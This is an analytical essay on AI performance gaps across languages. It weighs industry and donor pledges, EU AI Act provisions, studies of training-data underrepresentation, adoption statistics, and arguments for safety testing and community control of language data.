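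The Asia Group mentions a deadline only for the usage data, which companies are to publish by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, a voluntary common format for organisations to disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. Researchers at Brookings concluded that the framework would be more effective with stronger verification and a clearer intended audience. A company could therefore describe its multilingual work in general terms without anyone checking the details.

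The most detailed work by a signatory began before the summit. When Anthropic announced its Bengaluru office, it said that six months earlier it had begun collecting better and more representative training data in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Telugu and Urdu, and that its models had improved as a result. It was also building evaluations with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, two of the organisations behind the Samiksha health benchmark. Experts at Indian nonprofits were helping with these evaluations, which cover tasks in fields such as agriculture and law.

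Anthropic was acting on premise 2 by adding data and on premise 4 by adding tests, but this work was under way before the commitments, so it is not evidence that they changed anything. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in a brief advising developers to test for severe risks in several languages. This suggests that the industry has noticed the commitments, but it does not show what any developer has done.

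### The joint commitment on language

The Gates Foundation and its partners set a much larger goal in September 2026. Their joint statement, Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, goes through the argument almost premise by premise. It starts from underrepresentation:

- Low-resource languages have too small a place in the data, tools and benchmarks that developers use to build and test AI.
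- "As a result", their speakers often get systems that may be less accurate, less useful or less able to understand them.
- Poor translation can then lead to misunderstanding, exclusion or bad decisions.

The first step combines premises 1 and 4, because it covers benchmarks as well as training data. The second step is premise 2. Its wording ("often", "may be") is suitably cautious, since some models do nearly as well in Swahili as in English. But "as a result" leaves out the developers' choices, which also affect how large the gaps are.

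The statement argues that billions of people are missing out on a useful technology, but it never calls the gaps unjust. Its standard is that AI should work "well enough for speakers to accomplish what matters to them", which does not require equal scores. Premise 3 is more visible in the plans for collecting data, where the signatories want communities to give consent, own some of what they help to build and share in its value. These aims concern who decides and who benefits, so better scores alone would not meet them.

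Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists a wider range of supporters than the New Delhi list. They include African and Indian research groups, Senegal's digital ministry, the UK's foreign office, UNICEF and the World Bank, as well as Mistral and NVIDIA. Of the eleven companies the Asia Group names, Amazon, Anthropic, BharatGen, Google, Microsoft and Sarvam also signed this commitment, but Meta and Cohere did not. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, signed instead of the company.

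### What it would take to reach 3.4 billion people

The goal is that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice". Their languages are underrepresented in today's models, and they make up about 41 percent of the world's population.

The statement does not list the languages behind this number. The four lowest classes in the taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues also add up to 3.4 billion speakers, which may be a coincidence, but the match gives a rough idea of how the work might divide:

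| Classes | Languages | Speakers | Share of 3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 47 | 1.4 billion | 41% |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | 29% |
| 0 | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | 29% |

If the coalition's languages are distributed in a similar way, work on 47 of them would take it two fifths of the way to its goal, while reaching the last billion people would require work on more than 2,000. A target that counts people gives the coalition reason to begin with large languages such as Indonesian. The global utility measure of Blasi and colleagues also counts every speaker equally when its power is set to 1. Such a target is easy to defend as a way to help the most people quickly, but the coalition could report great progress even if there were none for most of the world's languages.

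"Able to use" also needs a definition. The chatbots in the June 2026 election test could all answer in Spanish, but often left out something a voter needed. The coalition could already count many of the 3.4 billion if a model only had to produce text in their language, but it would be much further from its goal if the model had to give reliable health advice. One of the coalition's four areas of work is to develop assessments and benchmarks that measure real gains against the goal, and how demanding the goal is will depend largely on the thresholds in those tests. The other areas are open data, working tools, and safe deployment that protects privacy and consent.

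The promise to include voice makes the goal more useful to people who cannot easily type, but also harder to meet, because in many languages speech recognition errors would add to the chatbot's own.

The signatories say that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and that what remains is a decision to act. This is most convincing for languages such as Slovenian, where better safety training can close much of the gap, and less convincing for Fijian and Quechua, which first need more text. Their statement adds that people need electricity, an internet connection and affordable devices, which an AI company cannot supply by improving its models.

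### Money for language data

The joint statement names no budget, and the coalition plans to work out its structure and governance over the coming year. An earlier grant gives some idea of how much donors have spent so far. In September 2025, the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to Masakhane, an African research organisation (*Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025). The grant is for language models and tools to serve 1 billion people who mainly speak African languages. That comes to about half a cent per person in total, and about $1.5 million a year for all the languages together.

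Such a grant can pay for datasets and tests that many developers reuse, so cost per person understates its possible effect. The grant could not pay for training a large model and keeping it up to date. The joint commitment therefore depends heavily on whether the companies that signed it use the data in their own models. The signatories say they need to set benchmarks "and ensure model-makers use them". This goes further than the promise in New Delhi, but they do not say how they would do it.

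Donors justify this spending with much the same argument. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, a programme with the Gates Foundation, Masakhane's African Languages Hub and Google.org, argues that when datasets, models and tools represent a language poorly, its speakers face barriers to education, health information and public services. This is plausible where services have moved onto AI systems, but a weak model does not by itself stop anyone from getting advice at a clinic that still answers questions in person.

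The argument can also become exaggerated as it spreads. In an article on a $10 million pledge for African languages from donors including the Gates Foundation, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada, Devex writes that developers train most models predominantly in English and Mandarin. That description does not fit web text, since Common Crawl has fewer pages in Chinese than in German. The donors' case does not depend on Mandarin being dominant, because African languages have very little text either way.

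### What European law requires

Unlike these pledges, the EU AI Act is legally binding. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. Developers must train, validate and test these systems on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Developers must also check the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination.

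The article covers language only through these general terms. Suppose a company sells employers in Malta a system that ranks job applications. Many applicants might write in Maltese, so a developer that used only English applications would struggle to show that its data was representative. The article does not similarly protect a Zulu speaker in Durban, because the Act covers systems that companies sell or use in the European Union.

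Article 10 relies on premises 1 and 2 because it assumes that unrepresentative data is a likely cause of bad or biased results, so it is an indirect way to secure equal performance. A developer could collect a representative set of Maltese applications and still build a system that ranks them badly. Conversely, GPT-5.4 answered medical questions as well in Zulu as in English, although Zulu text is scarce.

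Article 13 comes closer to requiring a fairness evaluation. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for. An employer in Malta could use this information to compare results for Maltese and English applications. But people can disagree about when such disclosure is "appropriate", and neither article requires a system to work comparably well in every language.

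Both articles also leave out most everyday uses of chatbots. A refugee in Germany who describes chest pain to a general chatbot in Pashto is probably not using a high-risk system in the legal sense, because the developer does not market the chatbot for diagnosis or triage. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models include duties to document the model and publish a summary of its training content, but they do not set a minimum quality for answers in Pashto either.

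Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied to most such systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### What experts advise and what companies report

Governments also get expert advice from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bhatia and colleagues cite it for the finding that progress in AI is "jagged", with especially poor performance in languages other than English. The Frontier Model Forum cites it for identifying multilingual safety as an underdeveloped research area that needs tests in realistic scenarios. The uneven performance supports premise 2, and the shortage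 of safety research supports premise 4. The Forum adds that the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety, makes multilingual safety a shared international priority.

Such advice does little for users unless developers publish results. In 2025, Peppin and colleagues at Cohere Labs called on developers to be more open about how their models serve different languages. Cohere later joined the New Delhi commitments, but published accounts of them mention no duty to report scores by language. Many of the recent model releases that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined came with no multilingual test results.

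Bhatia and colleagues worry that the New Delhi promise could become "a mere box-checking exercise". They would let companies choose which findings to act on. But they want companies to publish detailed results periodically and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved since. For example, a developer that consulted Hausa-speaking nurses would have to tell them the model's score, and then the new score after the next release.

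Bhatia and colleagues also want people outside the companies to run tests. Some developers already give researchers access to their models, but Bhatia and colleagues object that this lets a company choose its own evaluators. They propose legal protection for good-faith research, like the protection companies offer people who look for security flaws in software. Government safety institutes could do some of the testing, but their 2025 language test used open-weight models, which they could test without the developer's permission. For a closed model, an outside evaluator still depends on the company's terms of service.

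## Why training data became the central justification, and the rival grounds

Most of these pledges start from training data, although their signatories want people to get useful answers. Training data became the usual starting point largely because it is convenient. Anyone can look up how many web pages exist in a language, even if nobody has tested a chatbot in it, and a shortage of text sounds like something a developer can fix. The argument also took shape before chatbots, when researchers examined how programs classify photographs.

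### From photographs to text

Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, studied Open Images and ImageNet, two image collections that developers often use to train image classifiers. They identified the country of origin for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. Of those 2 million, more than 32 percent came from the United States, 2 percent from India and 1 percent from China. In ImageNet, the American share was about 45 percent.

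The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Programs trained on either collection recognised these bridegrooms far less reliably than those in the standard test images, and the one trained on ImageNet often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. The argument already had its present form, in which a count shows that a place is underrepresented and a test shows worse performance there. But the researchers did not retrain a program on more Indian weddings, so they inferred that underrepresentation caused the worse performance without testing it.

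*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) started from performance instead. It tested how well programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

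None of the companies said in their descriptions what training data they had used. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that it contained too few faces like the ones the programs got wrong, but they could not check. They could still show that the gap existed without knowing its cause. They did find an imbalance in two existing benchmarks, where 80 and 86 percent of the people had lighter skin, so a company could report a good average without noticing the problem.

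Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the criticism of data to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argue that even an enormous collection of web text is not necessarily diverse, because some people are not online, some write on sites that crawlers rarely reach, and filters remove what others write. For example, one large collection excluded every page that contained any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, which probably also removed pages by and for gay and transgender people. The paper is mainly about whose views English text contains and covers other languages less.

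*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) has a separate section on languages. In its example, a model explains in English that dolphins are mammals but replies in Czech that it does not know. The report describes such gaps as "often a product of" how well the training data represents a group, and it distinguishes text by a group from text about it. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) sorts 21 risks into six areas, the first of which is discrimination, hate speech and exclusion.

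Language models suited this argument even better than image programs did. Most developers draw on the same web, so a language's share of Common Crawl, which is public, could stand in for its share of many undisclosed datasets. Testing models in hundreds of languages instead would have taken years and required fluent speakers of each.

### What the appeal to data can do

People may cite training data to predict where a system will fail, explain why it fails, propose a remedy or say who is responsible. The argument from data is stronger for some of these purposes than for others.

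The argument from training data is most useful for prediction. A language's share of web text correlates closely with its average translation score, and Common Crawl publishes shares for many languages that have few tests or none. An agency that could test only ten languages would do well to start with widely spoken ones that have little web text. But the share is the same whichever model a person uses, so no one could have predicted from it that Claude Haiku 4.5 would do so much worse than GPT-5.5 in Fijian. The share is also a poor predictor of which tasks will go wrong. Even in the photograph study, programs recognised some kinds of image about equally well across countries.

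Scarce text is a convincing explanation for poor performance in the worst-served languages, but it leaves open why the text is scarce. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, yet according to *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled data in it. One reason the paper gives for such neglect is that there is less money in building data for people who can use the technology in English.

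Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, make a similar argument about Bengali, which has roughly 285 million speakers and a literary history of more than 1,400 years. They attribute its shortage of data to decisions about funding and academic credit, since researchers get less recognition for building a dataset than for designing a model. This account is compatible with the data explanation but traces the shortage to choices people made and could change.

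The argument from training data is less reliable as a guide to remedies. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) calls better training datasets "the only solution" and says there is no technical workaround. The study is about how many people use AI, so it did not test any remedy. Other evidence contradicts the claim. Safety training made a model much safer in Slovenian without additional Slovenian web text, and reasoning improved GPT-5.5's translations to and from Fijian.

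Roy and Roy argue that even equal amounts of data would leave Bengali behind, because tokenizers cut its script into small pieces. In their illustration, the error message "list index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. If that ratio were typical, the 30 billion tokens in a major Bengali collection would hold about as much content as 11.5 billion English tokens. Languages with hardly any text need more of it, but for a language like Bengali, a better tokenizer would help models get more from the existing text.

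The appeal to data is weakest at assigning responsibility, because one can observe that the web has far more text in English than in any other language without identifying anyone who did wrong. Shankar and colleagues point out that the creators of the image collections built them for specific purposes, and that problems may arise when others adopt them for new ones. On that view, responsibility lies with whoever uses a dataset without checking that it suits the people concerned. Bender and colleagues also hold the collectors responsible. They want developers to gather only as much data as they can document, because undocumented data can cause harm that nobody can trace or correct.

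Buolamwini and Gebru distinguish transparency, which means providing information about who is in the training and test data, from accountability, which means reporting performance for each group and working to close the gaps. By these definitions, a company that published the share of each language in its training data but no performance scores would be transparent but not accountable.

### Little data, good service

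The argument from training data is easier to judge in cases where the quality of service doesn't match the amount of data. Zulu has little text, but GPT-5.4 did as well on one set of medical exam questions in Zulu as in English, probably because of cross-lingual transfer. Researchers noticed this transfer long before chatbots became popular. Bender and colleagues cite a study of a model trained on 104 languages. In four low-resource languages, it did better on grammar and name-recognition tasks than models trained on a similar amount of text in one language alone.

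Developers still owe Zulu speakers an evaluation. We know about the good result only because someone tested the model, and a clinic that relied on the amount of Zulu text in the training data might have rejected a model that would have served its patients well. The result does not extend to other models, since Qwen2.5-72B got most of the same Zulu questions wrong. It also can't be assumed to hold for other tasks, because 75 multiple-choice questions cannot show whether GPT-5.4 gives a worried parent clear advice.

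On these questions, Zulu speakers cannot complain that scarce data has put them at a disadvantage. They can still ask the developer to test the system's answers, but the reason is now that they may act on those answers.

### Plenty of data, poor service

Spanish, by contrast, has more web text than almost any other language, but the chatbots that answered American voters' questions in June 2026 gave accurate and complete answers less often in Spanish than in English. An evaluator who tested only languages with little data would have missed this gap.

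Here the case for evaluation depends on how a chatbot's errors affect voters. If a chatbot leaves out a registration deadline and a person misses it as a result, they may lose the chance to vote, regardless of how much Spanish text the model was trained on.

Someone could defend the appeal to data by counting post-training examples as data too. The chatbots may have seen too few examples of complete answers in Spanish. But developers rarely publish how many such examples they use, so the broader claim lacks the public count that made the original useful for prediction. It is also harder to refute, because almost any failure could be blamed on the lack of some example that would have prevented it.

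### Data taken without consent

Suppose a company copies thousands of hours of stories from a community's sound archive without asking. It trains a speech recognition system on them, and the share of words the system gets right in that language rises from 60 to 90 percent. This would count as a success in a fairness evaluation, because the language is better represented and the performance gap is smaller.

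The community may still have a serious complaint. Some of the stories may be meant only for certain people, or the company may charge the community for a service built from its own recordings. In the Stanford interview, Koyejo says that outsiders have often collected data from communities and given nothing back.

The company still owes an evaluation to the people who will use the system, since even at 90 percent accuracy the system gets one word in ten wrong. But whatever the score, addressing the community's complaint would require the company to disclose what it took and let the community decide whether it may keep using the recordings. A benchmark is also a collection of people's language, so an evaluator who built one by copying more stories from the archive would repeat the wrong.

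### Harm in use

In the Spanish case, the reason for testing was harm, and harm can justify an evaluation whatever caused the failure. Some harms do not involve training data. *When AI Doesn’t Understand You*, an opinion piece in Undark, describes official online forms in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu whose rigid formatting rules rejected valid surnames, which prevented people from registering for exams. More Tamil training text would not have fixed this problem.

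To prevent harm, an evaluator has to know what people use a system for. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schoolwork was the leading use in about two thirds of countries, and it was more common in poorer ones. An evaluator trying to prevent harm would therefore test explanations of maths and science before film recommendations.

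The same records show why usage alone is a poor guide to which languages to test. In Africa and Asia, people used English with the chatbot more than the estimated number of English speakers would suggest. Most languages in which models averaged below about 65 percent on a standard exam appeared less than a hundredth as often as English. People may have switched to English because the chatbot worked badly in their own language, or many early users may have been students whose schools taught in English. Daepp and Slaughter don't claim to know the cause, and models have improved since then.

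An evaluator who looked only at such records would find very little Hausa and might conclude that few Hausa speakers were at risk. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* warned in 2021 that when people change their language or dialect to suit a system instead of reporting its faults, developers find it harder to see whom it serves badly. The report recommends asking people how they adjust their prompts to get a useful answer. Counts of web text also help, because they can flag a language that hardly anyone uses with a chatbot.

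### What the adoption figures show

People who give up on AI because it works badly in their language may also lose out, if a better system would have helped them. Misra and colleagues at Microsoft looked for signs of this in data from 147 countries and economies. They classified each by its dominant language and compared the share of working-age people who used AI. In 2025, the share was 9.9 percent where the dominant language was low-resource and 21.3 percent elsewhere.

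Many of the countries with low-resource languages are also poor, which could explain the gap. The researchers therefore adjusted for income per person, access to electricity, internet use and the age of the population. This removed more than four fifths of the gap. In their main estimate, a gap of 2.1 percentage points remained, equal to about 20 percent of AI use in the low-resource group. The table shows that estimate and three alternatives.

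| Method | Difference in AI use (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with weighted countries | −2.07 | −3.76 to −0.38 |
| Weighting alone | −2.32 | −3.89 to −0.75 |
| Weighting combined with regression | −1.69 | −3.48 to 0.09 |
| Ordinary regression | −1.88 | −3.77 to 0.01 |

All four estimates point in the same direction, but two of their intervals include zero. Even the main estimate is compatible with a shortfall anywhere from 4 to 38 percent. The range is wide partly because few countries in the comparison group resemble those with low-resource languages. After weighting, the comparison group provided about as much information as 21 countries would.

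The classification of countries is also rough. Benin and Chad count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language in both, although many people there mainly speak other languages. In Benin these include Fongbe, which GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote poorly. Ivory Coast, where French is also official, counts as low-resource. Misra and colleagues report that other classifications gave similar or larger effects. They did not adjust for literacy, though they recognise that low literacy can keep people from using AI even where the official language has plenty of text.

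Language therefore probably holds back AI use, but by an uncertain amount and by much less than the raw figures suggest. The researchers hypothesize that poor performance drives people away. The adoption figures are consistent with this, but the study did not test it directly because it did not measure how well AI worked in each country.

More recent figures suggest that better performance attracts users. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) says that adoption sped up in Asia in the first quarter of the year partly because models had improved in Asian languages, with the largest changes in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. But Japanese has plenty of web text, so Japan is not an example of scarce data.

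According to the same report, 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South. By the second quarter, those figures had risen to 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although the North's usage rate remained about 1.8 times the South's.

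Low adoption is not always harmful. A farmer who never consults a chatbot that is weak in Hausa misses its good advice but also avoids its bad advice. Evaluators have to test the chatbot's answers to find out which matters more.

### Safety as a condition of release

Safety is a reason for developers to test AI systems before anyone gets hurt. Olofsson argues that when companies or governments use high-risk systems in multilingual populations, reliability in each relevant language should be "a safety requirement, not a localisation feature". Undark similarly calls on national regulators to require language audits of any AI used in public services.

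This ground has two advantages over an appeal to training data. It applies to a well-documented language such as Slovenian as much as to Hausa, since safeguards can fail in both. It also gives English speakers a reason to care, because someone who wants dangerous instructions can ask in a poorly protected language and translate the answer.

A company can satisfy a safety requirement by withdrawing a service. If its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa, it can block medical questions in Hausa and leave the English version running. Hausa speakers would be safe from the chatbot's mistakes but would get no medical help from it. Blocking may be the right decision until the chatbot improves. A critic who argues that the company should also improve it needs a claim about fairness, such as that Hausa speakers should have the same access to reliable health information as others.

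### Control over how a language is used

Olofsson's main objection is to what she calls the "dataset fallacy", the assumption that people are included in AI once training data represents their language. A company can add Yoruba text and raise its Yoruba score while still deciding alone which data to use, what counts as working well and where to deploy the system. In Olofsson's terms, it has extended coverage without giving up control. She proposes that communities have authority over how others collect, use and share their language data, not just be consulted. Benchmark scores would no longer be the main measure of inclusion.

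Researchers who want to help a small language often begin by recording as much of it as they can. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), the linguist Steven Bird argues that this continues a colonial habit of treating Indigenous languages as material for outsiders to extract. He argues that researchers should begin by asking what a community wants, which may not be a translator or a speech recogniser.

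Some organisations already work this way. Masakhane, a network of more than 2,000 African researchers, supports data sovereignty, which Olofsson describes as communities choosing the data that represents them, keeping ownership of it and deciding how it is used. Papa Reo, a project of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, applies a similar principle to the Māori language. The broadcaster considers itself the guardian of the recordings people give it, and licenses them for purposes that benefit Māori.

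The objection is correct that a score cannot show who made the decisions. But Olofsson's claim that the multilingual gap "is not closing" is wrong if it refers to performance, since translation scores have risen faster in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The claim is more plausible if it refers to power, though the article gives only examples of this and does not measure change over time.

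Local control also does not guarantee good answers. A community could own every recording in a dataset and still have a speech recogniser that mishears the name of a medicine. That error could harm a patient whoever owns the data, so community-run systems need as much testing as commercial ones.

It can also be unclear who may decide for a language. A broadcaster with roots in its community can ask the people who gave it recordings. But Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in several countries, and they will not all agree about whether a company should use their language or on what terms. For large languages, it may be more realistic to get consent from the people who contribute the data and to involve a range of speakers in decisions that affect everyone.

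Speakers can also take control of the evaluation. In March 2026, the mobile industry body GSMA and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, launched a challenge in which participants look for safety failures in African languages and in mixtures of languages. The results will go into a reusable benchmark. Olofsson welcomes the project because it lets African practitioners write the standards. They may still find that a model works badly because it was trained on too little text, but they will have set the criteria for judging it.

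### The case for keeping data at the centre

Defenders of the data argument can reply that data is the part of the problem developers can change and measure. A company can't undo the decades of funding decisions that left Bengali with so little data, but it can pay people to write or record more, count what they produce and see whether scores improve. A demand to share power is harder to turn into an engineering task.

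This is a good reason for developers to pay attention to data. It is less persuasive for everyone else, because outsiders such as regulators, journalists and clinics usually cannot see what a closed model learned from. They can more easily measure its performance by asking it questions and scoring the answers, much as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the face programs.

Defenders can also point out that recent plans for collecting data include consent. Koyejo told Stanford that some communities are developing licences that let AI developers use their data while contributors keep their rights, and that others are building their own models. The joint commitment of September 2026 also includes consent, along with partial local ownership and a share in the value.

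These terms address the complaint about taking data without asking, at least for new collections. They only partly address Olofsson's objection, because owning a dataset does not necessarily give people a say over the products that companies build with it. Consent is also hard to withdraw. If a community objects to how a company uses its recordings, the company can delete the files, but this does not change a model already trained on them unless the developer retrains or replaces it.
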